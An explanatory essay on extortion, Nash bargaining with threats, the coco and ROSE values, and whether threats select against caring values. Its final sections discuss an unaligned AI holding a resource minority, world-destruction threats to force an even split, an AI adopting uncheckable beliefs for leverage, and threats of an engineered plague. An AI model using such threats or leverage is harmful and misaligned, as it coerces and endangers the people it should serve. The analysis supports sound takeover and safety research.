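# Extortion, bargaining leverage and the selection of final values

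## The claim that caring is a bargaining weakness

Extortion is the use of threats to obtain resources or concessions, leaving the victim worse off than if the threatener had been absent. People usually study it as a crime or a bargaining problem, and take both parties' aims as given. A small and fairly speculative literature, much of it by philosophers and researchers concerned with the very long-term future, is about whether extortion also affects which aims survive. If some people care about things that others can easily damage, they may repeatedly lose money or power to threats against those things. Over a long enough period, most of the influence might then pass to people who care about fewer things.

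Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether the long-run future is likely to go well, gives a simple example of the problem. Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources, which she will spend on things he does not value at all. Whether he gives in, or refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. He cannot make the same threat against her, because she does not care what happens to animals.

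In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions under which threats work, Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500. She demands $1,000. Bob does better by paying if he thinks the chance that she will press the button is more than one in ten. Suppose instead that Alice threatens to mistreat animals, which would cost her $500, and that Bob would give up his whole $10,000 to prevent it. Carol, who is indifferent to animals, would give nothing, so Alice has no reason to threaten her this way.

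### The argument in five steps

That Alice can squeeze Bob once does not show that caring loses out in the long run. The longer claim runs as follows.

1. **Some final values are cheap to damage.** Final values are what an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. An agent's exposure is how much harm, by its own values, others can do to it for each unit of resources they spend. Bob's exposure to Alice is 20, since she can do him $10,000 of harm for $500.
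2. **Whoever can credibly threaten that harm gains leverage.** A threat is a declared intention to harm another agent unless it complies, where carrying it out would not otherwise serve the threatener. It is credible if the target believes the threatener would go through with it, often because of a commitment, meaning a step that binds an agent to a later action it might otherwise not take. Leverage is the ability to improve one's share of a bargain by making the disagreement point (what each party gets if bargaining fails) worse for the other side than for oneself.
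3. **Leverage moves resources.** Money, land or concessions pass from the agent with high exposure to the agent making the threat.
4. **Moved resources change which values have influence later.** Influence here means the power to shape what happens, whether through wealth, numbers or political control.
5. **So selection favours values with low exposure.** Selection pressure is a systematic tendency for some values or strategies to gain influence or copies at the expense of others. Callous agents, whose final values give no weight to the suffering or loss of others, are among those it would favour.

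Step 1 has some support in Forethought's suggestion that certain bads may take far fewer resources to produce than any goods that would make up for them. But exposure to threats is different from compassion. Carol has money of her own, and a button that destroys it would work on her as well as it works on Bob. A collector who loves only porcelain is highly exposed without being kind. Someone who cares only about a distant nebula that nobody can reach has almost no exposure and need not be callous. The argument therefore implies an advantage for values that are hard to threaten, and callousness helps only against threats that work through the suffering of other people or animals. The argument leaves open which moral views are easiest to threaten.

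Step 2 is harder than it looks, because once Bob has refused, Alice gains nothing by pressing the button and loses $500. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, extortion works well only when the threatener stands to gain much more than she risks, when the target can save little by holding out compared with what he could lose, and when the threat hurts the target far more than the threatener. Alice's threat meets these conditions reasonably well. She risks $500 to gain $1,000, and carrying out the threat would hurt Bob twenty times as much as it hurt her. By refusing, Bob would save $1,000 if she was bluffing, but would lose $9,000 more than he would by paying if she wasn't. (The mathematician John Nash gave a formula for how far a threat shifts the final division.) Extorters also look for the most vulnerable target, and a threat against something that many powerful people value may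 turn all of them against the person who makes it, so Bob's position is worst if few others care about animals.

The evidence for step 3 in this literature is thin. Forethought raises the possibility that people with the correct moral view might be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat. On this conjecture, Bob would have a second handicap, since he would be less inclined to make threats than Alice as well as easier to threaten. Forethought acknowledges that it has not studied the subject in depth and that little public writing on it exists, partly because people fear that discussing threats will encourage them.

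Steps 4 and 5 assume that nothing offsets the losses to extortion, but something might. People with impartial, altruistic views discount the future less, so they may save more and perhaps have more children. Forethought treats this as a way altruistic values could gain ground without persuasion or coercion. Extortion would have to outweigh this advantage for altruistic values to lose ground. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally rich, and Bob's wealth grows one percentage point a year faster because he saves more. He can then lose only about half a per cent of his wealth to Alice each year before he starts to fall behind, because each payment also makes her richer. Nobody knows whether real extortion would take more or less than half a per cent.

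### Trade, extortion and retaliation

Paying someone to treat animals better is not always a response to a threat. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes Victoria, a vegetarian who could pay people who are undecided about eating meat to give it up. Both sides would prefer this to no deal. Yet her payment looks much like Bob's, since both exchange money for sparing animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that threats and offers share one logical structure. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

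What separates them is the default, the outcome that would have held without the interaction. Following the definitions in *Factors of extortion scenarios*:

- In **trade**, both parties change what they do and both end up better off than under the default.
- In **extortion**, one party threatens to push the other below the default unless it gets resources, usually at some cost to itself.
- In **retaliation**, one party harms the other, also at a cost to itself, but only in response to something uncooperative or harmful that the other did.

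If Alice already keeps hens in cages because cages are cheapest, and Bob pays her to let them out, that is trade. If she has no interest in hens and buys the cages only to get Bob to pay her to let them out, that is extortion. If Bob then cancels a profitable contract with her to punish the attempt, he is retaliating.

Retaliation can change the arithmetic of step 2. Suppose Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would now cost Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000, so the harm she can do per dollar falls from $20 to $4.40, and she is risking $2,500 to gain $1,000. Most people think retaliation is more legitimate than extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* explains this on practical grounds, since the average person gains from living where others will punish harm and loses from living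 where others can extort.

*Extortion and trade negotiations*, a short essay, gives a more formal test that treats extortion as a sequence of moves. The extorter either leaves the default alone or makes a threat, the victim surrenders or resists, and if the victim resists, the extorter carries out the threat or drops it. To count as extortion, surrender must be the extorter's best outcome and must leave the victim worse off than under the default. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the extorter than either dropping it or the default, and it must also leave the victim worse off than under the default. Hard bargaining fails this last condition, because a seller who walks away only returns the buyer to the default.

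All of this depends on agreeing what the default was, and people often disagree. In the best-known example, from the philosopher Robert Nozick, a slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave could have predicted, since a beating was coming anyway, but a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen, since nobody should be beating him at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat and the slave's compliance coerced.

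That seems right for the slave, but it causes problems in Bob's case. If Alice has always caged hens and offers to stop for a fee, she can say that caged hens were the predictable outcome, so she is selling an improvement. Bob can say that nobody should cage hens, so she is charging him for something she already owes. The philosopher Michael Gorr makes the recipient's preferences decisive in every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he accepts that if Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to give it up for a fee, Smith is coercing Jones. On that view, a person with wide moral concern would be a victim of extortion almost everywhere, including by every farmer who offered to stop caging hens for a fee.

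The definition of a threat in step 2 avoids this result by comparing what someone does with a prediction of what they would otherwise have done. A farmer who cages hens for profit makes no threat, because she benefits from the cages whether or not Bob pays her. Applying this definition requires knowing what someone would otherwise have done, which is difficult. Ord calls this a problem of "counterfactual trust" and notes that people are often unsure what they themselves would have done without a deal. Alice also has a strong incentive to tell Bob that she was going into the egg business anyway, even if she wasn't.

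The distinction between extortion and trade matters a little less for the selection argument than for ethics. Victoria loses money when she pays people to stop eating meat, just as Bob does when he pays his extorter, and in both cases the money goes to someone who cares less about animals. But Victoria is buying an improvement and can stop when the price is too high, while Bob pays only to get back to where he started. Bob's payments can also give him a reputation that attracts more extorters, whereas a reputation for honest trade mostly attracts trade.

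### Three routes of selection

The first way a value can lose ground is for its holders to lose resources, as the five steps describe. Bob cares about animals as much as before, but he has less to spend on them each year. Nobody needs to intend this. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes a photographer who sells compromising pictures back to adulterous couples. He may never have set out to catch anyone. But if photographers who avoid the places where couples meet leave the trade because they cannot make a living, only those who work there and profit from secrets will remain, even though no individual photographer has changed his mind.

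People might also choose successors whose values are harder to exploit. Bob could leave his money to a trustee who feels nothing for animals, so that nobody can extort her by threatening them. But she would also have no reason to spend the money on animals. Bob would do better to let her handle the negotiations and leave the spending decisions to someone who shares his concerns. People seem reluctant to hand power to those with different aims. Forethought observes that politicians pick advisers who broadly agree with them and ask for help in carrying out their worldview, and most people choosing an heir would presumably do the same.

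The third route is for agents to rewrite their own values, deliberately or by slowly adjusting to pressure. Forethought's example is the Mormon Church, for which polygamy was a defining practice until the US federal government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. So over a few generations, outside pressure can change what people believe as well as what they do. The example fits the present argument only loosely, because the government wanted to end the practice itself and was not using the Church's attachment to it to extract something else. The same passage mentions countries that gave up slavery and the slave trade under pressure from Britain, where coercion worked against a callous practice.

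### Values and strategies

Bob can instead keep his values and change his strategy. Values rank outcomes, while a strategy is a rule for what to do in given circumstances, and the same values can go with very different strategies. He can care about animals as much as ever and never pay. The US government has a public policy of refusing to pay ransom to terrorists. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that refusing can make sense even for a government that values a captive's life far more than the sum demanded, because payment invites further kidnappings.

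This matters because selection acts on behaviour. Overcoming Bias' *On Evolved Values*, a post about biological evolution, says that evolution favours creatures whose beliefs and values together produce roughly the behaviour of someone who believes the truth and wants many descendants. Any other mixture that leads to the same behaviour does equally well. Likewise, if Bob refuses extortion as reliably as Carol does, Alice can get nothing out of either of them. Extortion then gives Carol no advantage over Bob, and step 3 fails even though Bob's exposure is as high as before.

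Refusing may still lead to a very bad outcome by Bob's own values. If he refuses and Alice carries out her threat, he keeps his money and influence, but the animals suffer and are worse off than if he had paid. Threats can therefore harm what Bob cares about without selecting against his values, and a policy that protects his influence in the long run may be bad for the animals in the meantime.

There are two reasons to doubt that the equivalence would be exact. The post on evolution claims it only for the environments in which selection took place, and a new kind of threat might lead Bob and Carol to act differently even though the old ones did not. Bob, unlike Carol, also has a motive to break his rule. Once Alice has filled the cages, his values all favor paying just this once, and if Alice expects him to give in, she has a reason to buy the cages. Whether selection acts on the values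 of people who care or only on their strategies therefore depends largely on how well they can keep refusing and convince others that they will.

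## Nash's threat game: how a threat changes a division

Alice asked Bob for $1,000, but he would have given up his whole $10,000 to protect the animals, so she might have asked for $5,000 or $9,000. How much someone can extract with a threat depends on how the two sides would divide things anyway and on what each would lose if talks broke down. John Nash's bargaining theory is the standard way to calculate this.

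### Dividing the gains from a deal

In 1950, Nash began with cases where circumstances fix the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without a deal. Each side's gain from a deal is what it gets beyond that. Nash's solution is the deal with the largest product of the two gains. Multiplying favours balanced deals, since gains of 5 and 5 give 25 while gains of 9 and 1 give 9.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements competing to control the far future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering in them. Each side scores 100 if it wins outright and 0 if it loses. Suppose the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, so the disagreement point is 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists. Each side can give up what it cares about least, so some compromises give both sides higher scores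 than these. On Tomasik's assumptions about which compromises are possible, the product of gains peaks when the ecologists get about 88 and the welfarists about 34. If the two sides were evenly matched and their values were unchanged, the same assumptions would give the ecologists 63 and the welfarists 61.

The rule is simpler when the two sides can pay each other in something they both value at a constant rate, such as money. Economists call this transferable utility. Each side then gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what the deal adds. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, give the example of a manufacturer and a distributor who share the profit on an item equally. If the manufacturer finds an outside buyer, each extra dollar that buyer would pay above the cost of production raises the manufacturer's payoff by 50 cents and lowers the distributor's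 by the same amount. A better fallback therefore increases a side's payoff even if neither side has made a threat.

### Choosing a threat first

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to cases where the parties can choose their threats. Each side first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and these commitments set the disagreement point. The sides then bargain as before. Since both can foresee the outcome, each picks the threat that will bring it the best final deal, even if it would hate to carry the threat out.

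Suppose two agents, C and K, hold 50 units of resources each. C wants only resources, while K also wants to avoid a certain harm. K would give up to w units to avoid it, and C would have to use c units to inflict it. K has no way to threaten C.

1. If talks fail, C is left with 50 − c. K still has its 50 units but suffers the harm, so K's position is worth 50 − w.
2. If they reach a deal, C spends nothing and the harm does not happen. The deal therefore adds w + c to what the two of them have between them.
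3. Each side gets half of that on top of its disagreement payoff. C ends with 50 − c + (w + c)/2, which simplifies to 50 + (w − c)/2, and K gets the rest.

If w is 40 and c is 10, the disagreement point is 40 for C and 10 for K. The deal adds 50, so C ends with 65 and K with 35. C gains 15 units without spending the 10. In Alice's case, w is $10,000 and c is $500, so her best demand is $4,750.

The threat gains C nothing if carrying it out would cost C as much as K would pay to avoid it. If it would cost more, C does better not to make the threat. Penalties for carrying out threats would work in the same way, by raising c.

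At w = 200 and c = 10, the formula gives C 145 units, which is more than exist. K would accept this division, since refusing would leave it at −150, but it has only 50 units to hand over, so C takes everything. C would already take everything at w = 110, and K loses no more resources by caring more than that.

If C can also choose how much harm to threaten, the amount it can gain depends on K's exposure. At an exposure of 4, C gains 15 units by threatening to spend 10, gains 30 by threatening to spend 20, and takes everything K has by threatening to spend about 33. At an exposure of 3, C would have to threaten to spend all 50 of its units to take everything. So K can lose everything in this model without being extraordinarily compassionate.

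### Counter-threats

Now suppose that K can do w′ units of damage to C at a cost to itself of c′. C's final holding becomes 50 + [(w − c) − (w′ − c′)]/2. If K can destroy 40 units of C's resources for 10, the two threats cancel and the split returns to 50–50, as if neither side could threaten the other. But the disagreement point is now zero for both sides, because each would spend 10 and lose 40 if talks broke down.

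C cares only about resources, so K can hurt C only by destroying them. C can therefore never lose more than it owns, but the harm it can threaten has no such limit. Suppose again that w is 200 and c is 10, and that K could destroy C's remaining 40 units for free. The formula would still give C 125, so C would take everything. K can match a modest threat by threatening C's resources, but not a threat to something K values at several times what the two of them own together.

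### Why strength of feeling drops out

The result depends on how K trades the harm against resources, not on how strongly K feels about things in general. If all of K's utilities were ten times larger, for resources and for the harm alike, every product of gains would also be ten times larger, so the same deal would still have the largest product. But if K cared twice as much about resources and just as much about the harm, it would give up at most 20 units to avoid the harm, and would lose 5 units instead of 15. Caring more about resources therefore protects K in the same way as caring less about the harm.

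The most K would give up to stop C also depends on what else K could do with the resources. Suppose K could prevent the same amount of suffering somewhere else for 5 units, and doesn't care where the suffering happens. K would then give up no more than 5 units to stop C, and a threat that would take C 10 units to carry out would be useless.

Some people will not name a price. Tomasik discusses sacred values, on which offers of money can make people less willing to compromise, though they may give ground in return for another sacred value. It is hard to say what w would be for such people. In the model they look like a K with an enormous w, who would hand over everything, but in practice they might be the least likely to give in.

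### Ten rounds

A single loss of 15 units wouldn't decide which values shape the future, so the selection argument depends on repetition. If w and c stay at 40 and 10, K pays 15 units each time, has 5 left after three rounds and nothing after four. K would more likely pay less as it got poorer, perhaps losing a constant fraction each round. If it lost 10 per cent a round for ten rounds, it would keep 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, of its holdings. K's 50 units would shrink to about 17, and C would have about 83 if it received all the payments.

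The damage depends on how long a round lasts. After one round K has 45 units and C has 55, so K's resources would have to grow 22 per cent more than C's in each round for the two to stay level. If a round takes a year, K has no hope of doing that. If a round takes 25 years, K needs to grow only about 0.8 percentage points a year faster, which K might just manage by saving more.

The calculation also treats each round as a separate bargain. If K knows that nine more demands will follow the first, it has another reason to refuse, which the single-round formula leaves out.

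### What the model assumes

In Nash's model nobody ever carries out a threat, because both sides know w and c, each believes the other's commitments are binding, and they always reach a deal. So C never suffers the loss that carrying out its threat would cause it, and K loses only resources.

Nash's original game assumes that something will hold both sides to their threats, but binding commitments are hard to come by. Nothing binds Alice to hers, and Bob would be right to refuse $4,750 if he thought she probably wouldn't carry it out. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply similar reasoning to two players who meet indefinitely and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there. The result applies better to neighbours, trading partners and rival states than to strangers who meet once.

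Abreu and Pearce also address a less obvious weakness, which is that many divisions are stable once both sides have made their threats. In the example with w = 40 and c = 10, C gets 40 and K gets 10 if talks fail, so neither side does worse by accepting a split that gives C between 40 and 90. If C expects K to insist on keeping 50, its best response is to accept 50, even though its threat is credible. Nash's product rule selects 65–35 from this range. Abreu and Pearce give a firmer reason for choosing that division by developing a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue. But their argument concerns idealised players, and real people in K's position may well hold out for an even split.

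Real negotiations also fail. Tomasik asks why two evenly matched bull seals fight over a harem when they could split it and avoid injury. One possible reason he gives is that the seals judge their chances differently or have an incentive to deceive each other. K also has an incentive to deceive C, since C would gain only 5 units if it believed that K would pay no more than 20. If C doesn't believe K's claims about what it would pay, C may demand too much, and the threatened harm may happen.

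The model still applies even if C cannot hurt K directly. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a scheme in which the extorter demands a fee from one player and promises, if that player refuses, to reward the player's rival for making a move that hurts the player. This can work against a player who wants only money, so it would work on C too.

### The coco value

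The 65–35 split isn't peculiar to Nash's product rule, which is only one way to divide a surplus. Kalai and Kalai show that when utility is transferable and both sides know the payoffs, the solutions that Nash, John Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten proposed for bargaining with threats all give the same division. Kalai and Kalai call it the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, and give a formula for it.

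The coco value comes from splitting any two-player game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each player receives half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's coco value is the best result in the cooperative part plus what that player can guarantee in the competitive part.

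In their example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where people will buy 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they will buy 100. If both go to the same place, they split the customers evenly. One seller earns $1 on each hot dog and the other earns $2. They earn the most in total if the $1 seller takes the airport and the $2 seller takes the beach, making $40 and $200, an average of $120 each. In the competitive part, both would go to the beach and make $50 and $100. Half the difference is $25, so the $1 seller should end up with $25 less than the average, or $95, and the $2 seller with $25 more, or $145. The $2 seller therefore pays the other $55 to stay at the airport.

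For C and K, the cooperative part gives 50 each. In the competitive part, C can leave the difference at zero by doing nothing, or make it 30 by inflicting the harm. Moving half of that 30 from K to C gives 65–35 again. Kohlberg and Neyman, in *Cooperative strategic games*, define a value for any number of players that also takes into account their ability to threaten one another. For two players, it equals the coco value.

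The coco value also depends on how much a threat would hurt the player making it. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, each player starts with 2, and the first can cut the second's payoff to 0. If doing so doesn't lower the first player's own payoff, the coco value is 3–1. If it would lower that payoff by more than 2, the value stays at 2–2. A popular alternative, based on what each player can secure alone, gives 3–1 in both cases, so a player can gain from a threat that nobody would want to carry out.

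Kalai and Kalai offer the coco value mainly as advice to an arbitrator and say that they are not trying to describe how people behave, so it is not a prediction that K will pay. Players can decline arbitration and play the original game, in which C would have no reason to harm K. The argument for the coco value is that it is the only rule that satisfies six conditions of efficiency, fairness and stability. One of these, monotonicity in actions, requires that a player never gain by losing an option.

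Kalai and Kalai defend this condition with the example of two neighbours who share a lawn. Either can water it, which is worth 1 to whoever does it and 5 to the other. One should water and the other should pay 2, so that both get 3. If one neighbour's sprinkler then broke and the arbitrator let the other water without being paid, the one with the broken sprinkler would get 5, so both neighbours would have a reason to break their own sprinklers first. The coco value avoids this by keeping the split at 3–3.

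The coco value counts the remaining neighbour's refusal to water as a threat. She would lose 1 by refusing and the other neighbour would lose 5, so she gets (5 − 1)/2 = 2 more than she would by watering the lawn. That seems fair if they share the lawn. Kalai and Kalai concede that it may seem unfair if she owns the lawn and her neighbour only enjoys looking at it, because she would be charging him for something she wants to do anyway. The payoffs are the same in both cases, and the coco value does not depend on who owns the lawn.

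### Rules that reward threats less

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the forum author Diffractor objects that the coco value encourages people to keep looking for worse things to threaten. Anyone who invents a way to hurt others gains from it in every later negotiation, even if they never use it. If you can do something that makes no difference to you but that I would pay $1,000 to avoid, then under the coco value I should give you $500.

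Diffractor traces the problem to monotonicity in actions, the principle that having more options should never leave a player worse off. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If the car had a steering wheel, the opponent could insist that this driver sometimes swerve too. Similarly, I might pay a lot to someone who would otherwise hurt me through no choice of their own, but that doesn't mean I should pay someone who could simply choose not to hurt me.

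Diffractor's first proposal was to make the disagreement point an equilibrium, where each side does what is best for itself given what the other is doing. The players would fall back on it if talks failed, and any agreement would split the gains over it equally. C would not give up 10 units to inflict a pointless harm, so the fallback is 50–50 and C gains nothing from the threat. However, many games have several equilibria, and the proposal has no principled way to choose between them. With more than two players, it is also unclear what a group could expect to get on its own, since that depends on whether everyone else cooperates.

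A commenter raised an objection that matters more for the selection of values. If the fallback is whatever each side would want to do if talks failed, people can gain by changing what they want before they bargain. Suppose C came to enjoy the harm slightly, so that inflicting it was worth 1 unit to C instead of −10. C would then inflict it if talks failed, making the fallback 51 for C and 10 for K. Splitting the gains from there would give C 70.5, so although the rule would no longer reward C for being callous, it would give C a large reward for being slightly cruel.

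Diffractor later proposed a rule that avoids this jump, called the ROSE value, for "random-order surplus extraction". A randomly chosen player moves first and commits to an action. Assuming the other player would respond with whatever suits them best, the first player pays them just enough to do what is best for the pair instead. The second player can then suggest an even better joint plan and keep the surplus. Each player's value is the average of what they get from going first and going second.

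Hurting the other player doesn't help here. A pure harm reduces the victim's payoff from acting selfishly and the pair's total payoff from cooperating by the same amount, so the first player can extract no more than before. In the simplest case, where C can act and K can only pay, C gets the most it could get without any payment and K gets the rest. The table shows C's share under each rule when K would pay 40 to avoid the harm.

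| What inflicting the harm does for C | Nash and coco | Equilibrium fallback | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs it 10 | 65 | 50 | 50 |
| Costs it nothing | 70 | anywhere from 50 to 70 | 50 |
| Benefits it by 1 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 51 |

A drawback of ROSE, however, is that nobody can end up with more than the best payoff they could have had without payments, so people who can do a lot for others at little benefit to themselves get almost nothing for it. One reader gave the example of a baker who has already made a loaf and can either hand it over or throw it away. If the loaf is worth $5 to a customer, the coco value gives the baker $2.50, but under ROSE the customer should pay only one cent. The baker can do better by agreeing on a price before buying the ingredients, but even then the customer need only cover the baker's costs plus a cent.

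The baker's problem is hard to avoid. Throwing away a loaf that someone else values at $5 has the same payoffs, apart from where they start, as pressing a free button that does someone $5 of harm. Any rule that depends only on payoffs, and ignores what each side had to begin with, must therefore pay both the baker and the extorter or pay neither. A rule that pays only the baker has to depend on the default, which is what people disagreed about in Nozick's example of the slave.

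ROSE also guarantees monotonicity in actions only for whoever moves first. When utility isn't transferable, a game can have several ROSE solutions, and Diffractor has not proved that every such game has one. ROSE protects against threats to destroy other people's utility, but Diffractor's own thought experiments suggest that subtler threats can still work. C also has no reason to accept the rule if it can make its threats binding, since it gets 65 under Nash's rule and only 50 under ROSE. Diffractor admits to having no argument that such rules follow from more basic principles about how agents would behave.

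## One per cent against ninety-nine: the threat to destroy the world

C and K began with 50 units each, and C's threat worked because carrying it out would have hurt K much more than C. That calculation doesn't require C to be rich. A group with one per cent of the world's resources might do as well as a group with half of them, if it could threaten enough harm. The main reason to expect otherwise is that a majority can usually do whatever a minority does, on a larger scale.

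### Splitting into ninety-nine groups

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applies this idea to artificial intelligence. He supposes that humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and that an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from theirs, controls the other 1 per cent. Humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, all hundred parties should end up with equal shares on average, and humans would keep 99 per cent of the influence over the long-run future.

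This relies on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it, which matters because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run.

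The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof in game theory that the second player in certain games cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could use the same strategy. Christiano explained in the comments that the humans' own AI would find good plans by the same procedure as the unaligned one, so neither side would need to spy on the other.

Financial strategies are the easiest to copy. If the AI profits from an investment, humans can make the same investment and keep the proceeds. An agent can also gain by working with others who share its values, and a majority has more such partners than a minority. Other strategies are harder to copy, such as exploiting obscure parliamentary rules that happen to favour one set of values. Christiano concedes there is no clean argument for the assumption. He treats it as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail.

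### Taylor's symmetry result

The mathematics behind the 99 groups comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Each player in such a game chooses an action and receives a non-negative share of a prize, and the shares always add up to one. The game is symmetric, so a player's share depends on everyone's actions, not on who the player is. Some unknown fact about the world may also affect how large a share each action brings.

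Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above one, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, given the other side's policy. With k = 100, that is 99 per cent. Suppose one player in a hundred chooses an action by some lottery, and each of the other 99 independently runs the same lottery. The game treats all hundred alike, so each can expect a hundredth of the prize. The 99 don't need to know the unknown fact, because whatever makes the lone player's lottery good makes their copies equally good.

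The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. Suppose five people each pick red or blue. Everyone who picked the more common colour pays a dollar, and the others split the money. Two allies who pick different colours always gain at least 50 cents between them from the other three. If everyone starts with a dollar, the allies end with at least $2.50 of the $5, so a three-fifths majority can't be sure of getting more than half.

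Majorities can sometimes do much better than their numbers suggest. In another of Taylor's games, everyone who picks the most popular action shares the prize. If there are a thousand actions and the majority secretly agrees on one at random, outsiders will almost never guess it and so get almost nothing. Taylor's main reservation is that the best action in real life depends on where one is and what one has. The majority would have to copy the minority's way of turning its situation into resources, which may be hard to infer from the minority's actions.

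### The demand for an even split

In Taylor's games, nobody can make the prize smaller. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that in the real world, a threat to destroy value can be a bargaining tool, with unpredictable results.

As an example of value-sensitive bargaining, Christiano supposes that 99 per cent of agents have values X and 1 per cent have values Y. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split.

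Without the threat, the Y-agents have 1 per cent of the world's resources and the X-agents have 99 per cent. If the Y-agents would destroy everything when talks fail, and a destroyed world is worth nothing to either side, the disagreement point is zero for both. The gain from a deal is then all the world's resources, and Nash's method gives each side half. The starting shares make no difference because destruction would wipe them out, so the Y-agents would also get half if they began with 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

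Now suppose the Y-agents value a destroyed world as much as a fifth of an intact one. If talks fail, they have 0.2 and the X-agents have nothing, so a deal adds 0.8. Each side gets half of that, 0.4, and the Y-agents end up with 60 per cent. If the X-agents valued a destroyed world at 0.2 instead, the Y-agents would get only 40 per cent.

A minority that could destroy only part of the world would get less. The Y-agents' share would rise from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent if a breakdown in talks destroyed a tenth of the world, and to 25.5 per cent if it destroyed half.

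This differs from the usual account of bargaining under the threat of war. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that two well-informed states should prefer a settlement to fighting, on terms that roughly match each side's chance of winning. On that account, a minority with a one per cent chance of winning would get about one per cent. But if the war would destroy half of what they were fighting over, splitting the savings from peace equally would again give the minority 25.5 per cent. A weak party can gain much more from being able to make a war ruinous than from a slightly better chance of winning it.

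Wei Dai, another commenter on Christiano's post, suggested that an AI could also gain leverage through beliefs about who would win a war. It could look for a claim that its rival can't check and that implies the AI would probably win. It could then adopt that belief, wait for the rival to copy it, and negotiate a favourable deal. Christiano wasn't sure he understood the scheme, but replied that he wasn't imagining an AI that literally copied its rival.

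### Why the majority can't copy the threat

The X-agents could also threaten to destroy the world unless they kept their 99 per cent. That would gain them nothing, because the disagreement point is already zero for both sides. Ninety-nine groups can make 99 times as much money as one group, but their threat is no stronger, because the world can be destroyed only once. Threatening the Y-agents' own property wouldn't help either, since the Y-agents would lose it anyway if they destroyed the world.

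The even split depends on treating the X-agents as one party. If 99 X-groups and one Y-group all had to agree, Nash's product of gains would be largest when the X-agents kept 99 per cent. In theory, the majority could therefore protect itself by splitting up, but it is doubtful that this would work in practice, since the 99 groups want the same thing and the Y-agents could reasonably treat them as a single opponent. By the same arithmetic, ten groups with different values, each able to destroy the world, would get a tenth each, regardless of their wealth.

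Repeating this threat doesn't help the Y-agents either, because once they have half the world, threatening again to destroy it still gives them half. In the ten rounds between C and K, C could keep taking more because carrying out the threat would have left C with most of its resources. A threat to destroy everything also puts the threatener's gains at risk, so the division settles at a fixed point.

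### Who has little to lose

A minority can get more than half only if it can destroy the world and would lose less than the majority if the world ended. Neither condition has much to do with callousness. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips doesn't care about anyone's suffering, but it would lose every future paperclip if it destroyed the world. Animal lovers with one per cent of the resources could demand the same even split from a callous majority, if they had the means to destroy the world and the majority believed their threat.

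Some of the people with least to lose are unusually concerned about suffering. Dai noted that some people want to kill everyone to eliminate suffering, and could build AIs with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. In the example, they would value a destroyed world at much more than zero, so they would get a better outcome under Nash's method.

If the minority would rather destroy the world than keep the one per cent it already owns, its demand isn't strictly a threat. This preference also changes what the minority gets under the rules designed to reward threats less. The table shows the minority's percentage share of the world.

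| What a destroyed world is worth to the minority | Nash and coco | Equilibrium fallback | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 per cent of an intact world | 51 | 51 | 2 |
| 20 per cent of an intact world | 60 | 60 | 20 |

As with C and K, the equilibrium fallback protects the majority only if the minority would be bluffing.

The minority's threat also has to be credible, but less so if the demand is small. If the Y-agents demand half the world, the X-agents do better to refuse unless they think the chance that refusal leads to destruction is above about 49 per cent. If the Y-agents demand only one extra percentage point, the X-agents do better to give in once that chance is just over one per cent, at least if they ignore the demands that might follow.

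### Human fragility

A minority can also threaten people without destroying much else. An AI that serves people will want to keep them alive, because they want to live and may need time to work out what they want and tell it. Christiano points out that an AI that cares only about paperclips doesn't need people alive. It could gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on.

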